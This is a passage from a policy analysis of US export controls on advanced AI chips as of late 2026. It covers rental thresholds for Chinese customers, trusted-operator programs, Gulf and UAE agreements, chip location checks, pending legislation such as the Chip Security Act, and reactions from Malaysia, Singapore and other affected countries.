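On a literal reading, the operator must obtain a license within the 90 days, so an application still pending on February 17 would not be enough. The operator has no control over how quickly BIS decides. The threatened penalty is also vague. It could mean that the operator would lose access to new chips, which is serious for any cloud company, but could keep using the ones it has. BIS might also treat the continued rental as a violation in itself. The rule has a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions, for goods already on their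 way to a buyer.

Some operators may worry more about whether they have already broken the law. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes several "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Those operators could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, and punishing a company for relying on them would be harsh. A company that helped a Chinese customer choose, pay for and control particular chips might have a weaker defense, because the customer then begins to look like the buyer.

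### Licenses for five countries

The second main part of the rule has no size threshold. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are, unless the chips are for a qualifying company with American headquarters.

These five join a longer list. When BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, it restored the older requirements for three groups of countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia as well as China. Exporters can ship to Japan, India and most of Europe without a license unless there is a problem with the buyer or its tenants.

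The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which matters because smugglers can change their routes. India, through which C4ADS had traced one route, is not on the new list. BIS has threatened import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. It can also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

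A smaller part of the rule concerns chip designers. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is an AI chip for data centers unless there is adequate evidence that it isn't. BIS has given designers in places that need a license for AI chips fewer ways to provide that evidence, so that a company can't have its own chips made abroad instead of buying Nvidia's.

The rule's country requirement lets BIS review every order from a foreign company in a place it distrusts. A Malaysian hospital that wants one server for reading X-rays therefore needs a license, while a Japanese company can buy 100,000 GB300s without one and then rent 200 of them to a developer in Shenzhen. The March draft would have required only a simple review for the hospital, which was a better design in this respect.

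### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule applies when a chip is exported or its use changes in a foreign country, so it can't easily cover a chip that stays in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter, that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would fill this gap. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Everything inside the United States is already subject to the export regulations, so the act would cover a rented chip in Virginia as well as one in Tokyo. The act itself would not ban any rentals. BIS would still have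 to write a rule specifying which customers need a license and for how much computing power.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, and in early December Nanos and colleagues listed it among the pending measures.

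BIS has shown that it can do a good deal without the act, but a new law would give its control of rentals a firmer legal basis. BIS now has to treat the arrival of a Chinese tenant as a transfer of the chips, which is a strained interpretation if the tenant never physically handles them and leaves after a month. A company with enough money at stake might challenge that interpretation in court.

Some supporters of the bill think renting has become the easiest way around the controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. It adds that cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities more thoroughly, much as banks do. That would be a big change for a company that sells computing by the hour to anyone with a credit card.

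### Disagreements about the November rule

Critics can fairly say that Chinese customers can get around the rule by splitting their rentals. A developer could rent 300 GB200s from each of ten unconnected data center operators and have 3,000 chips without a license. A training run of 10^25 operations would take more than a year at any one of those sites, so the rule makes large training runs difficult, but it does much less to limit running finished models. BIS gives both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule, but the threshold suits only training.

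A lower threshold would catch more of these rentals, but it would also cover thousands of ordinary cloud customers. BIS could instead limit the total that one Chinese company rents from all cloud companies. To enforce that limit, it would need reports from every cloud company in the world, including those with no reason to cooperate.

It is also unclear whether BIS picked the right countries. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of the chips reaching China through other countries. If they are right, requiring licenses for Malaysia and Thailand leaves the main route open. One reply is that a government should watch both routes, and that sellers in the United States already need a license to send chips to China. Smugglers ignore that requirement, so the United States needs more investigators to stop them.

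Suppliers have gone much further than the rule requires. Even before it came out, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Ten days after the release, CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply smaller cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nanos and colleagues add that operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put related loans on hold.

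For these companies, the threshold is zero in practice. A supplier gains little from a customer with 50 chips' worth of Chinese business and risks a great deal if the customer turns out to have 500, so it is easier to refuse. This may please officials who want China to have less computing power. But BIS deliberately left small rentals alone and promised to consider larger ones individually, and neither concession helps much if the company renting out the chips can't get any. Lawyers are spending time on the exact threshold, but it will matter less than that suggests if suppliers stay this cautious.

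The way the government made the rule has also drawn comment. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do this. The press had been reporting on the plan for months, which weakens the usual defense that advance notice lets buyers rush through their orders.

BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The authorship might explain some of the loose wording, though BIS's own rules have often been loosely worded too. It may matter more once applications arrive, because BIS's licensing officers will have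 to decide what "an entity" means in a text that other people wrote.

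## Trusted operators: who may run a large cluster abroad, and on what terms

A government can limit who runs a foreign cluster instead of how large it may be, and let the companies it trusts build large ones. For example, an American cloud company can generally fill a data center in Johor with GB300s without a license, while a Malaysian company there needs a license for even a single GB300 server. The size of the site does not affect whether a license is needed.

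Trust can rest on at least four grounds:

- Headquarters. A company based in the United States is within reach of American courts and prosecutors. Its address is easy to check, but it isn't evidence that the company screens its customers well.
- Ownership. Owners can usually replace the managers, so a firm with a spotless record may change after a sale. Shell companies can make the real owner hard to find, as the Megaspeed case illustrates.
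- Audited conduct. Inspectors look at the guards, the computers, the staff and the customer list. This is the most direct evidence about a data center and the most expensive to collect, and it goes out of date.
- A government's guarantee. The host country promises to prevent diversion and risks its own chip supply if it fails. It has police and customs officers, which no company has, but it may also be the party that wants to steal something.

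### The validated end user program

BIS opened its validated end user program to data centers on October 2, 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains how approval works. The operator applies in advance, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must all agree. They may ask the host government for assurances and help with on-site reviews. BIS then adds the operator's name and locations to the export regulations, and American exporters can ship to those sites under one general authorization instead of applying for a license each time. The authorization covers almost everything a data center needs but excludes a category of military goods.

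In January 2025, BIS added two types of approved status for operators in the AI Diffusion Rule: universal status for global operators and national status for national ones. National status also required an arrangement between the company's government and the US government.

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the long appendix to the regulations that sets out the conditions for both. Among other conditions, an operator had to report any stake that a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country held in it, and any debt it owed to such a company. The exception for small investments covered only operators listed on a favored country's stock exchange, and only stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $10 billion, that meant stakes below 0.01 percent.

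The operator also had to stop depending on Chinese companies for advanced AI chips and networking equipment. It could hardly keep Huawei as a backup supplier in case Washington cut off its supply, which gave the United States more leverage.

The rules barred windows in the main server areas and required either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The site's computer security had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.

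Extra rules applied to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. If someone could copy the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that takes questions and returns answers. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, this applied to any connection faster than

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second,

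or about one megabit per second, far slower than most home internet connections.

These measures probably amount to about SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. A determined intelligence service could still get in. The appendix also called for procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but a company's procedures would probably do little to stop the host country's army.

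The operator had to vet staff who could enter the data center alone. It had to exclude anyone who had worked for China's government, military or intelligence services, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a Chinese company. The closer checks could have slowed hiring a good deal in places such as Singapore.

The conditions on customers were fairly loose. An operator could not transfer chips to Chinese companies or let Chinese military and intelligence bodies use them. It also needed permission to train a model above the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations for a customer from outside the favored countries. But BIS expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for inference, and said it would prohibit this only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. An approved operator could therefore in principle have rented thousands of chips to an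 ordinary Chinese company that wanted to run finished models. The November 2026 rule is stricter on this point than the 2025 rules were.

Operators had to send BIS a count of the chips at each site every February 1 and August 1, including chips they had lost, scrapped or resold. A company with universal status had to give 60 days' notice before it moved chips to another country. All operators had to keep records for five years, let BIS audit them, and notify it if they stopped meeting any condition. An honest operator would have reported a theft promptly, but a dishonest one could have waited up to six months for the next count and then submitted a false number.

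A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or everywhere, along with its access to new chips. BIS could also revoke the status of a company that had complied, if either government ended the arrangement between them. That would give the host government a reason to keep its commitments, but it would also make the status a risky basis for investing in a data center that will take years to pay for itself.

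The conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026. Three months later, BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, so the conditions that depended on that control no longer apply to anything.

### The exclusion for American companies

The November 2026 BIS rule instead uses a company's headquarters to help decide whether it needs a license. In Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries, "qualifying" companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can get chips without one. The only condition Morrison Foerster mentions for the seller is reporting the transaction to BIS.

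That is a much lighter burden than the one BIS had planned in 2025. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company that wanted to build a large site in Malaysia would normally have sought universal status and accepted its audits, staff vetting and chip counts.

The new approach has a reasonable defense. American companies already answer to American law, and investigators can reach their records and executives without another government's help. The largest also sell cloud services to federal agencies, so they must meet high security standards for at least part of their business.

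But being based in the United States is weak evidence that a company acts carefully. The largest criminal case over chip smuggling involves employees of Supermicro, an American company. The exclusion also covers qualifying companies that have never run a data center for a government customer.

The location of a company's headquarters is a better reason to distrust an operator than to trust one, and BIS uses it that way for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. A Chinese parent company can give orders to its subsidiary in Singapore, and Beijing can pressure the parent. An American parent can give orders too, but that doesn't help if nobody at headquarters knows what the local sales team is doing.

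### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf is the main test of trusted operators because the US government has agreed to supply large numbers of chips to local companies there as well as American ones. The planned quantities are much larger than those the Commerce Department is known to have authorized.

| Country | Plans | Known authorizations | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A 5-gigawatt campus, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no individual licenses for approved recipients since July 2026 | First 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
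| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain; a 500-megawatt site with xAI | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 | Work on a program for about 27,000 GPUs due to begin |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Terms not public | Not known |

Most of the Emirati and Saudi figures come from *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). It isn't clear whether G42 (the Abu Dhabi company developing Stargate UAE) and Humain were authorized to receive 35,000 chips each or 35,000 between them. If it was 35,000 each, each company's authorization came to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a whole country. Humain's would still have covered only 6 percent of the 600,000 chips it said it wanted.

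The split between American and local operators is clearest for Qatar, though the evidence is weak. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, lists 100,000 chips for the local company Qai and 200,000 for data centers run by American companies. For the UAE, the best source is a list of approved companies that BIS published in July 2026, but it doesn't include quantities.

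It is harder to establish what chips have been delivered than what is planned. In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). If cooling and other equipment took half of that power, the rest would run about 70,000 GB300s, twice the number authorized for G42 in 2025. Much of the site would therefore stay empty at first unless many of its chips arrived under other authorizations. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia said it had not changed its plans for the region despite Iran's attacks.

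### The UAE's approved list

The July rule is a simpler kind of trusted-operator program. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) identifies three groups that can receive AI chips in the UAE without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors don't qualify automatically.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027.
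- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The 2024 program required the Departments of Defense and Energy to agree as well. BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, and whether the applicant can comply with export law and has done so in the past.

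Approval doesn't remove the controls on particular uses and users. The November rule would still apply if G42 wanted to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a law firm's summary, adds that MGX, an Emirati company that BIS promised to treat favorably, is not on the list and still needs licenses.

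The public can't see much of what the approved companies have promised. Each entry gives a name and the kinds of goods the company may receive, but no security standard, inspection schedule or limit on chips. The two governments may have agreed on all of these in private. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and praises the country's own export controls. But the rule doesn't require anyone to publish chip counts or audit results, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are working.

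BIS's reasons for trusting the UAE go well beyond data center security and include its help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the rule to the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran. A close military partner has good reasons not to help China, but one that Washington badly needs also knows that Washington will be reluctant to punish it.

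According to the Federal Register notice, G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The notice doesn't define what becoming a U.S. company requires. Moving their head offices to Texas might be enough, in which case the same people could keep running the same machines in Abu Dhabi for the same owners. The condition could also require a sale to American investors.

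Saudi Arabia has no comparable list, so exporters still need licenses for Humain's chips. Licensing is slower, but BIS can attach conditions to each batch and withhold the next batch if Humain breaks them. In the UAE, BIS would have to remove a company from the list, which is a more public and drastic step.

Nvidia's troubles may also affect the Gulf projects. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected the company to honor its contracts after Jensen Huang's departure, probably with more attention to compliance and more checks on how buyers use the chips.

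### Inspections, customer records and staff

A condition is useful only if someone can detect when an operator breaks it. The most obvious way is to visit the site and count the chips. Thirty-five thousand GB300s fill about 486 of Nvidia's racks, so an inspector can walk past all of them in an afternoon, but a rack with empty slots or older chips looks much like one full of GB300s.

A better method is to check serial numbers at random. Suppose the operator's records list 35,000 chips and 5 percent of them have gone. An inspector who asks to see 60 randomly chosen chips has a

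1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the operator can't fill the gaps in time. With two weeks' warning it might borrow chips from another site, so the visit has to be a surprise or inspectors have to check all of the operator's sites on the same day.

To find out who is using the chips, inspectors need contracts, payment records and logs of who connected and from where, because site visits don't reveal this. These records can expose a Chinese customer whose name is on the contract, or whose engineers connect from Shenzhen without hiding their location. They are much less useful when the customer buys through a reseller, because the operator may have records only of the reseller. The inspector then has to go to a second company, possibly in another country, that never agreed to an audit.

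BIS has few people to inspect large clusters abroad. CNAS counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. If they worked in pairs and each visit took a week, including travel and paperwork, they could make about 135 visits in a 45-week year if they did nothing else. Assuming 200 large sites, they could visit each one about every 18 months. The Commerce Department fell far behind on similar inspections in the supercomputer era.

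Outside assessors would take over part of the work, as BIS planned in 2025. They can check locks and passwords at least as well as export officers. But an assessor paid by the operator has some incentive to be lenient, and a computer security specialist may not be good at tracing the owner of an offshore shell company.

### Locating a chip with timed signals

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the time this took. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

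maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a chip answers a signal from Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it is within about 500 kilometers, so it could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 kilometers away. Even a radio signal traveling at the speed of light would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip to Shenzhen. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer.

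The result is a circle on the map, and its size depends on the network. If the chip's processing and a poor connection add 20 milliseconds, the circle's radius grows by 2,000 kilometers, often making it too large to identify the country. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip answered in under 2 milliseconds. The method works best with many trusted servers near the data centers, which someone has to install and protect.

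A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can also defeat location checks by having a device in Malaysia respond for a chip in China. A chip that never connects to the internet can't respond, so officials would have to decide how long to wait before investigating. Some unresponsive chips will be broken, and others will be in secure sites with good reasons to stay offline.

Timed signals also can't detect remote rentals. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Johor and uses it from Shenzhen, the signals will correctly place the chip in Johor. The method could have settled much of the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, but it could not have shown who was using the company's other chips.

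### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location check. As of December 8, 2026, it was close to passing but not yet law.

Lawmakers introduced the chip-tracking bill in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

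Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July 2026, supporters were trying to attach the act and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, and that the Chinese government objected. The last committee chairman whose approval the supporters needed gave it on December 3. Attaching the bills to the defense bill matters because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

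The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that it includes all three bills. The House could vote within days, but the Senate and the president would still have to approve the final bill.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, attribute the sudden momentum partly to news of Jensen Huang's reported relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. A former White House official told the reporters that the defense bill would also require the Commerce Department to control remote access by license, which could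 strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

The Chip Security Act is less demanding than its supporters sometimes suggest. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips abroad. Commerce could choose a timed signal, a periodic inspection or some other method. Newsroom America's description suggests that a company's own written assurance might be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so operators could move incriminating chips before the auditors came. The objection is sound, though Commerce could still order surprise visits.

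The March text also required only techniques that were feasible when the act became law, which makes Nvidia's private remark to Foster more important than it looks. If the industry could persuade Commerce that timed signals were infeasible, Commerce could settle for inspections it has too few people to carry out. Negotiators softened one of the other two bills before December and may have changed this one too.

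One strength of the March version is that it applied to chips in any foreign country, and the passage Rehman quotes makes no exception for American operators. An American company in Johor could get its chips without a license but would still have to be able to show where they were.

### A careless American company and a careful state-owned one

Two hypothetical companies show how the four grounds can lead to very different conclusions. The first is an American cloud company with 20,000 GB300s in Johor. It sells some of its capacity through a reseller in Singapore and rarely asks who the reseller's customers are. One of those customers, a developer in Shenzhen, rents 1,000 chips. The second company is owned by a Gulf government and runs a cluster in its own country. It lets outside auditors see everything, and they have never found a problem.

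| Ground for trust | American company | State-owned firm |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Passes | Fails |
| Ownership | Passes | No Chinese owners, but a foreign state is in control |
| Audited conduct | Would fail a good audit of its customers | Passes |
| Government's guarantee | Doesn't need one | Has one, but from its own owner |

The American company is the greater risk if the concern is China. A thousand GB300s come to 60 million TPP, five times the November threshold, so the rental needs a license. But that requirement depends on what the company knows, and proving that it was more than careless could take years. The chips would pass every location check. Only the reseller's records would reveal the rental, and under a headquarters test, nobody has a reason to inspect them.

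The state-owned firm has more to lose from taking a Chinese tenant, since the government that owns it could forfeit the whole country's chip supply. But its good audits are much less reassuring about the theft of an American model, because the government can instruct the guards and administrators, and auditors might not learn about it until months later, if at all. The government could also take over the site at any time.

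A sensible policy would treat the two companies differently according to what they do. The American one needs closer supervision of its resellers. The state-owned one could run hospital systems or published models without much danger, but it would be a poor choice to store an American developer's best unpublished weights. The 2025 conditions made roughly this distinction. Outside the favored countries, approved operators could store the weights of the most advanced unpublished models only at sites that a company from the United States or a favored country owned or ran. BIS dropped that restriction in November 2026, along with its control on model weights.

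### Do the rules favor the largest American companies?

Smaller and foreign competitors have reason to complain. The UAE's approved list includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. CoreWeave and Anthropic are not on the list. They could apply, but chips are scarce, so a company that can order today has an advantage over one waiting for a decision.

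The approved American companies can also import security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal cameras, without individual licenses, while the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 can import only computing goods this way.

Fixed costs have a similar effect even when the conditions are the same for everyone. Suppose audits, lawyers and staff vetting cost $5 million a year. An operator with 2,000 GB300s at $45,000 each has spent $90 million on chips, so compliance costs almost 6 percent of that every year. For an operator with 200,000 chips, the same expense is less than 0.06 percent. Larger operators would spend more in total, but probably not a hundred times as much.

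In the five newly listed countries, the rules favor companies by nationality more than by size. A small American company that qualifies gets the same exclusion from the license requirement as Microsoft. A Malaysian company has to apply for a license, however large and careful it is, and some of its customers may rent from an American competitor in the same city rather than wait. If many do, American companies will gain market share in those countries without offering better security.

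The best argument for the current approach is that BIS can watch a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones. A large company also has more to lose, because it could lose access to chips everywhere after one scandal in Johor. But the known smuggling cases mostly involve large buyers.

At most, the argument justifies closer checks on companies that BIS doesn't know, until they have a record. It doesn't justify exempting American companies regardless of their record while giving a Malaysian company no way to earn the same exemption. The 2024 program was fairer in this respect, because a foreign operator could apply, submit to inspection and then get chips on the same terms as an American one. Few small companies could have afforded to take part, but BIS could have reduced the burden on small sites, for instance by accepting a cheaper audit from an operator with 500 chips.

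The published rules don't make clear whether the advantage for American companies was a goal or a side effect. When BIS announced the November rule, it said it was committed to the global adoption of American technology, and an exclusion for American cloud companies serves that aim as well as security. Foreign governments will probably conclude that the advantage was a goal, especially if their companies meet every condition and still have to wait.

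## What limits cost allies and what they gain

A government's view of American chip limits depends largely on whether they apply to its country, and the countries they apply to have changed. The caps of January 2025 would have limited how many AI chips a company in Portugal could buy, but not a company in Finland. Since November 2026, companies in both countries can buy as many as they like, but a Singaporean company needs a license to buy even one server.

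### Allies without a cap

The AI Diffusion Rule would have burdened the eighteen favored countries least. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker announced a site at Narvik in northern Norway, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. If these were GB300s, they would total 6 billion TPP, more than seven times what the rule allocated to a country in the middle group. Norway had no cap, so the companies would have had to provide little more than certificates and reports. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia planned a smaller cluster in Munich, with 10,000 chips and a budget of about €1 billion.

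These countries also stood to gain from their neighbors' caps. A developer that couldn't build in Warsaw might well have built in Stockholm.

### Partners under the caps

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the Diffusion Rule. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said it was in America's interest for the whole EU to buy chips without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, also objected separately.

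The allocation of 790 million TPP looks small beside what these countries had, ordered or later planned:

| Country | Project | Chips | TPP | Share of the country's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, with the Baltic states | Bid for a public AI "gigafactory" | About 30,000 (GB300s assumed) | 1,800 million | 228% |
| Portugal | Nscale's cluster for Microsoft at Sines | 12,600 GB300s | 756 million | 96% |
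| India | Government tender of January 2025 | About 14,400 H100s and H200s | 228 million | 29% |
| Switzerland | The Alps supercomputer in Lugano | About 10,750 GH200s | 170 million | 22% |

Alps would not have counted toward the cap because it was already running, but a successor would. Nscale's cluster in Portugal would have left everyone else in the country with room under the cap for fewer than 600 GB300s, apart from small orders, unless Nscale had won approval as a global operator. Microsoft has announced $10 billion of investment in Sines. The companies announced the cluster after BIS had stopped enforcing the caps, and they probably would not have chosen Portugal otherwise.

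Israel was the strangest case in the middle group, because Israelis could help design a cluster that their own country's cap would have barred from Israel. Nvidia has thousands of engineers there, and in 2020 it paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking technology links the chips in many large clusters.

India has sought access to American chips through diplomacy. In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Modi promised a joint "roadmap" for American-made AI infrastructure in India, and a trade statement a year later mentioned more trade in GPUs. Neither document promised a specific number of chips.

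### A border inside the single market

BIS favored ten EU members and capped the other seventeen. The EU is supposed to be a single market, where goods cross internal borders freely and companies can set up wherever they like. Suppose a German firm wanted to move 5,000 H100s from Munich to its own data center in Wrocław. European law would not treat this as an export, but American law would treat it as a reexport, which in 2025 would generally have needed a license that used up a tenth of Poland's allocation.

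The headquarters test made this worse. A Polish start-up could not have used the exception for favored countries, even for servers in Frankfurt, because its head office was in Warsaw. It could have rented from a German cloud company or moved its headquarters to Berlin, but neither option suits a member state that wants its own AI industry.

Bargaining with Washington would also have been awkward for EU members. BIS offered larger allocations to governments that gave security assurances, but the European Commission, not national governments, runs the EU's trade policy. EU law requires permits to move goods between member states only for a short list of the most sensitive items, which does not include AI chips. If Poland had promised Washington to stop chips from going on to Slovakia, it would have had trouble keeping the promise without breaking EU law.

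Washington had some reason to distinguish between EU members, because their customs services and security agencies differ in quality and Hungary had courted Chinese investment for years. But there are no routine customs checks between Germany and Poland, so a smuggler could drive the chips across the border. If BIS thought Poland was a serious diversion risk, it should have worried about Germany as well. Checking the operators would have made more sense than setting limits by country.

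### The hosts named in November 2026

The November rule removed this problem for the EU and created a different one in Southeast Asia and Brazil. Malaysia probably has the most money at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of approved data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35 percent of all approved investment in the country. Approved data center investment in 2021 was RM1.25 billion.

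Much of this boom has yet to be built. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, puts the industry's capacity at 1,400 megawatts. People in the industry estimate that about half of that capacity serves the Chinese market. By comparison, the 200 GB300s that a data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license draw 0.28 megawatts.

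Investors and lenders pulled back before the rule existed. In the week the Megaspeed scandal broke, YTL Power, whose data center arm is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new data centers had stalled and could remain so for up to six months. After the rule came out, a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". A source in Shanghai thought up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize.

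That last figure may exaggerate the damage. The same source explained that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, because locking in the price could be worth more than the penalty for leaving the electricity unused. Some of those data centers might never have been built anyway. Approvals also seem to have slowed earlier in the year: they reached RM95.8 billion in the first half, which leaves only about RM28 billion for the third quarter. *Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitmen pelabur ke Malaysia* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the chip restrictions have not weakened investors' commitment, but investors can stay committed, at least for a few months, to projects that their banks refuse to finance.

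Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers to follow the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington what the rules were, and would notify all 117 approved projects once it had officially communicated its requirements.

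Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set out a bargaining position on December 1. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The November rule contains no such condition. Anwar may have been describing wider trade talks, or confusing making chips with using them in data centers. If he was confusing the two, the governments will need to clear that up before they can negotiate.

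Five days later, Anwar said the talks were still going on. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), he had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects of the US restrictions because tens of thousands of workers might be affected. He also wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position.

Singapore may not wait for a joint negotiation. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that it first defended its reputation, calling itself "a trusted international business hub". Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that digital minister Josephine Teo spoke to the American deputy secretary of state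 about "trusted access", and that two days after the announcement the countries had agreed to follow up on arrangements for it. If Singapore gets its own arrangement, Malaysia will lose its most useful partner in any joint negotiation.

Singapore's listing also seems to have had as much to do with politics in Washington as with new evidence. In *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, Stan (2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore several times, until his own department was criticized. Singapore was listed even though it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on the security of chip and AI supply chains, in December 2025.

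The other three said less. According to Ang, a Thai vice minister said the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at data centers, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Brazil's government was also assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

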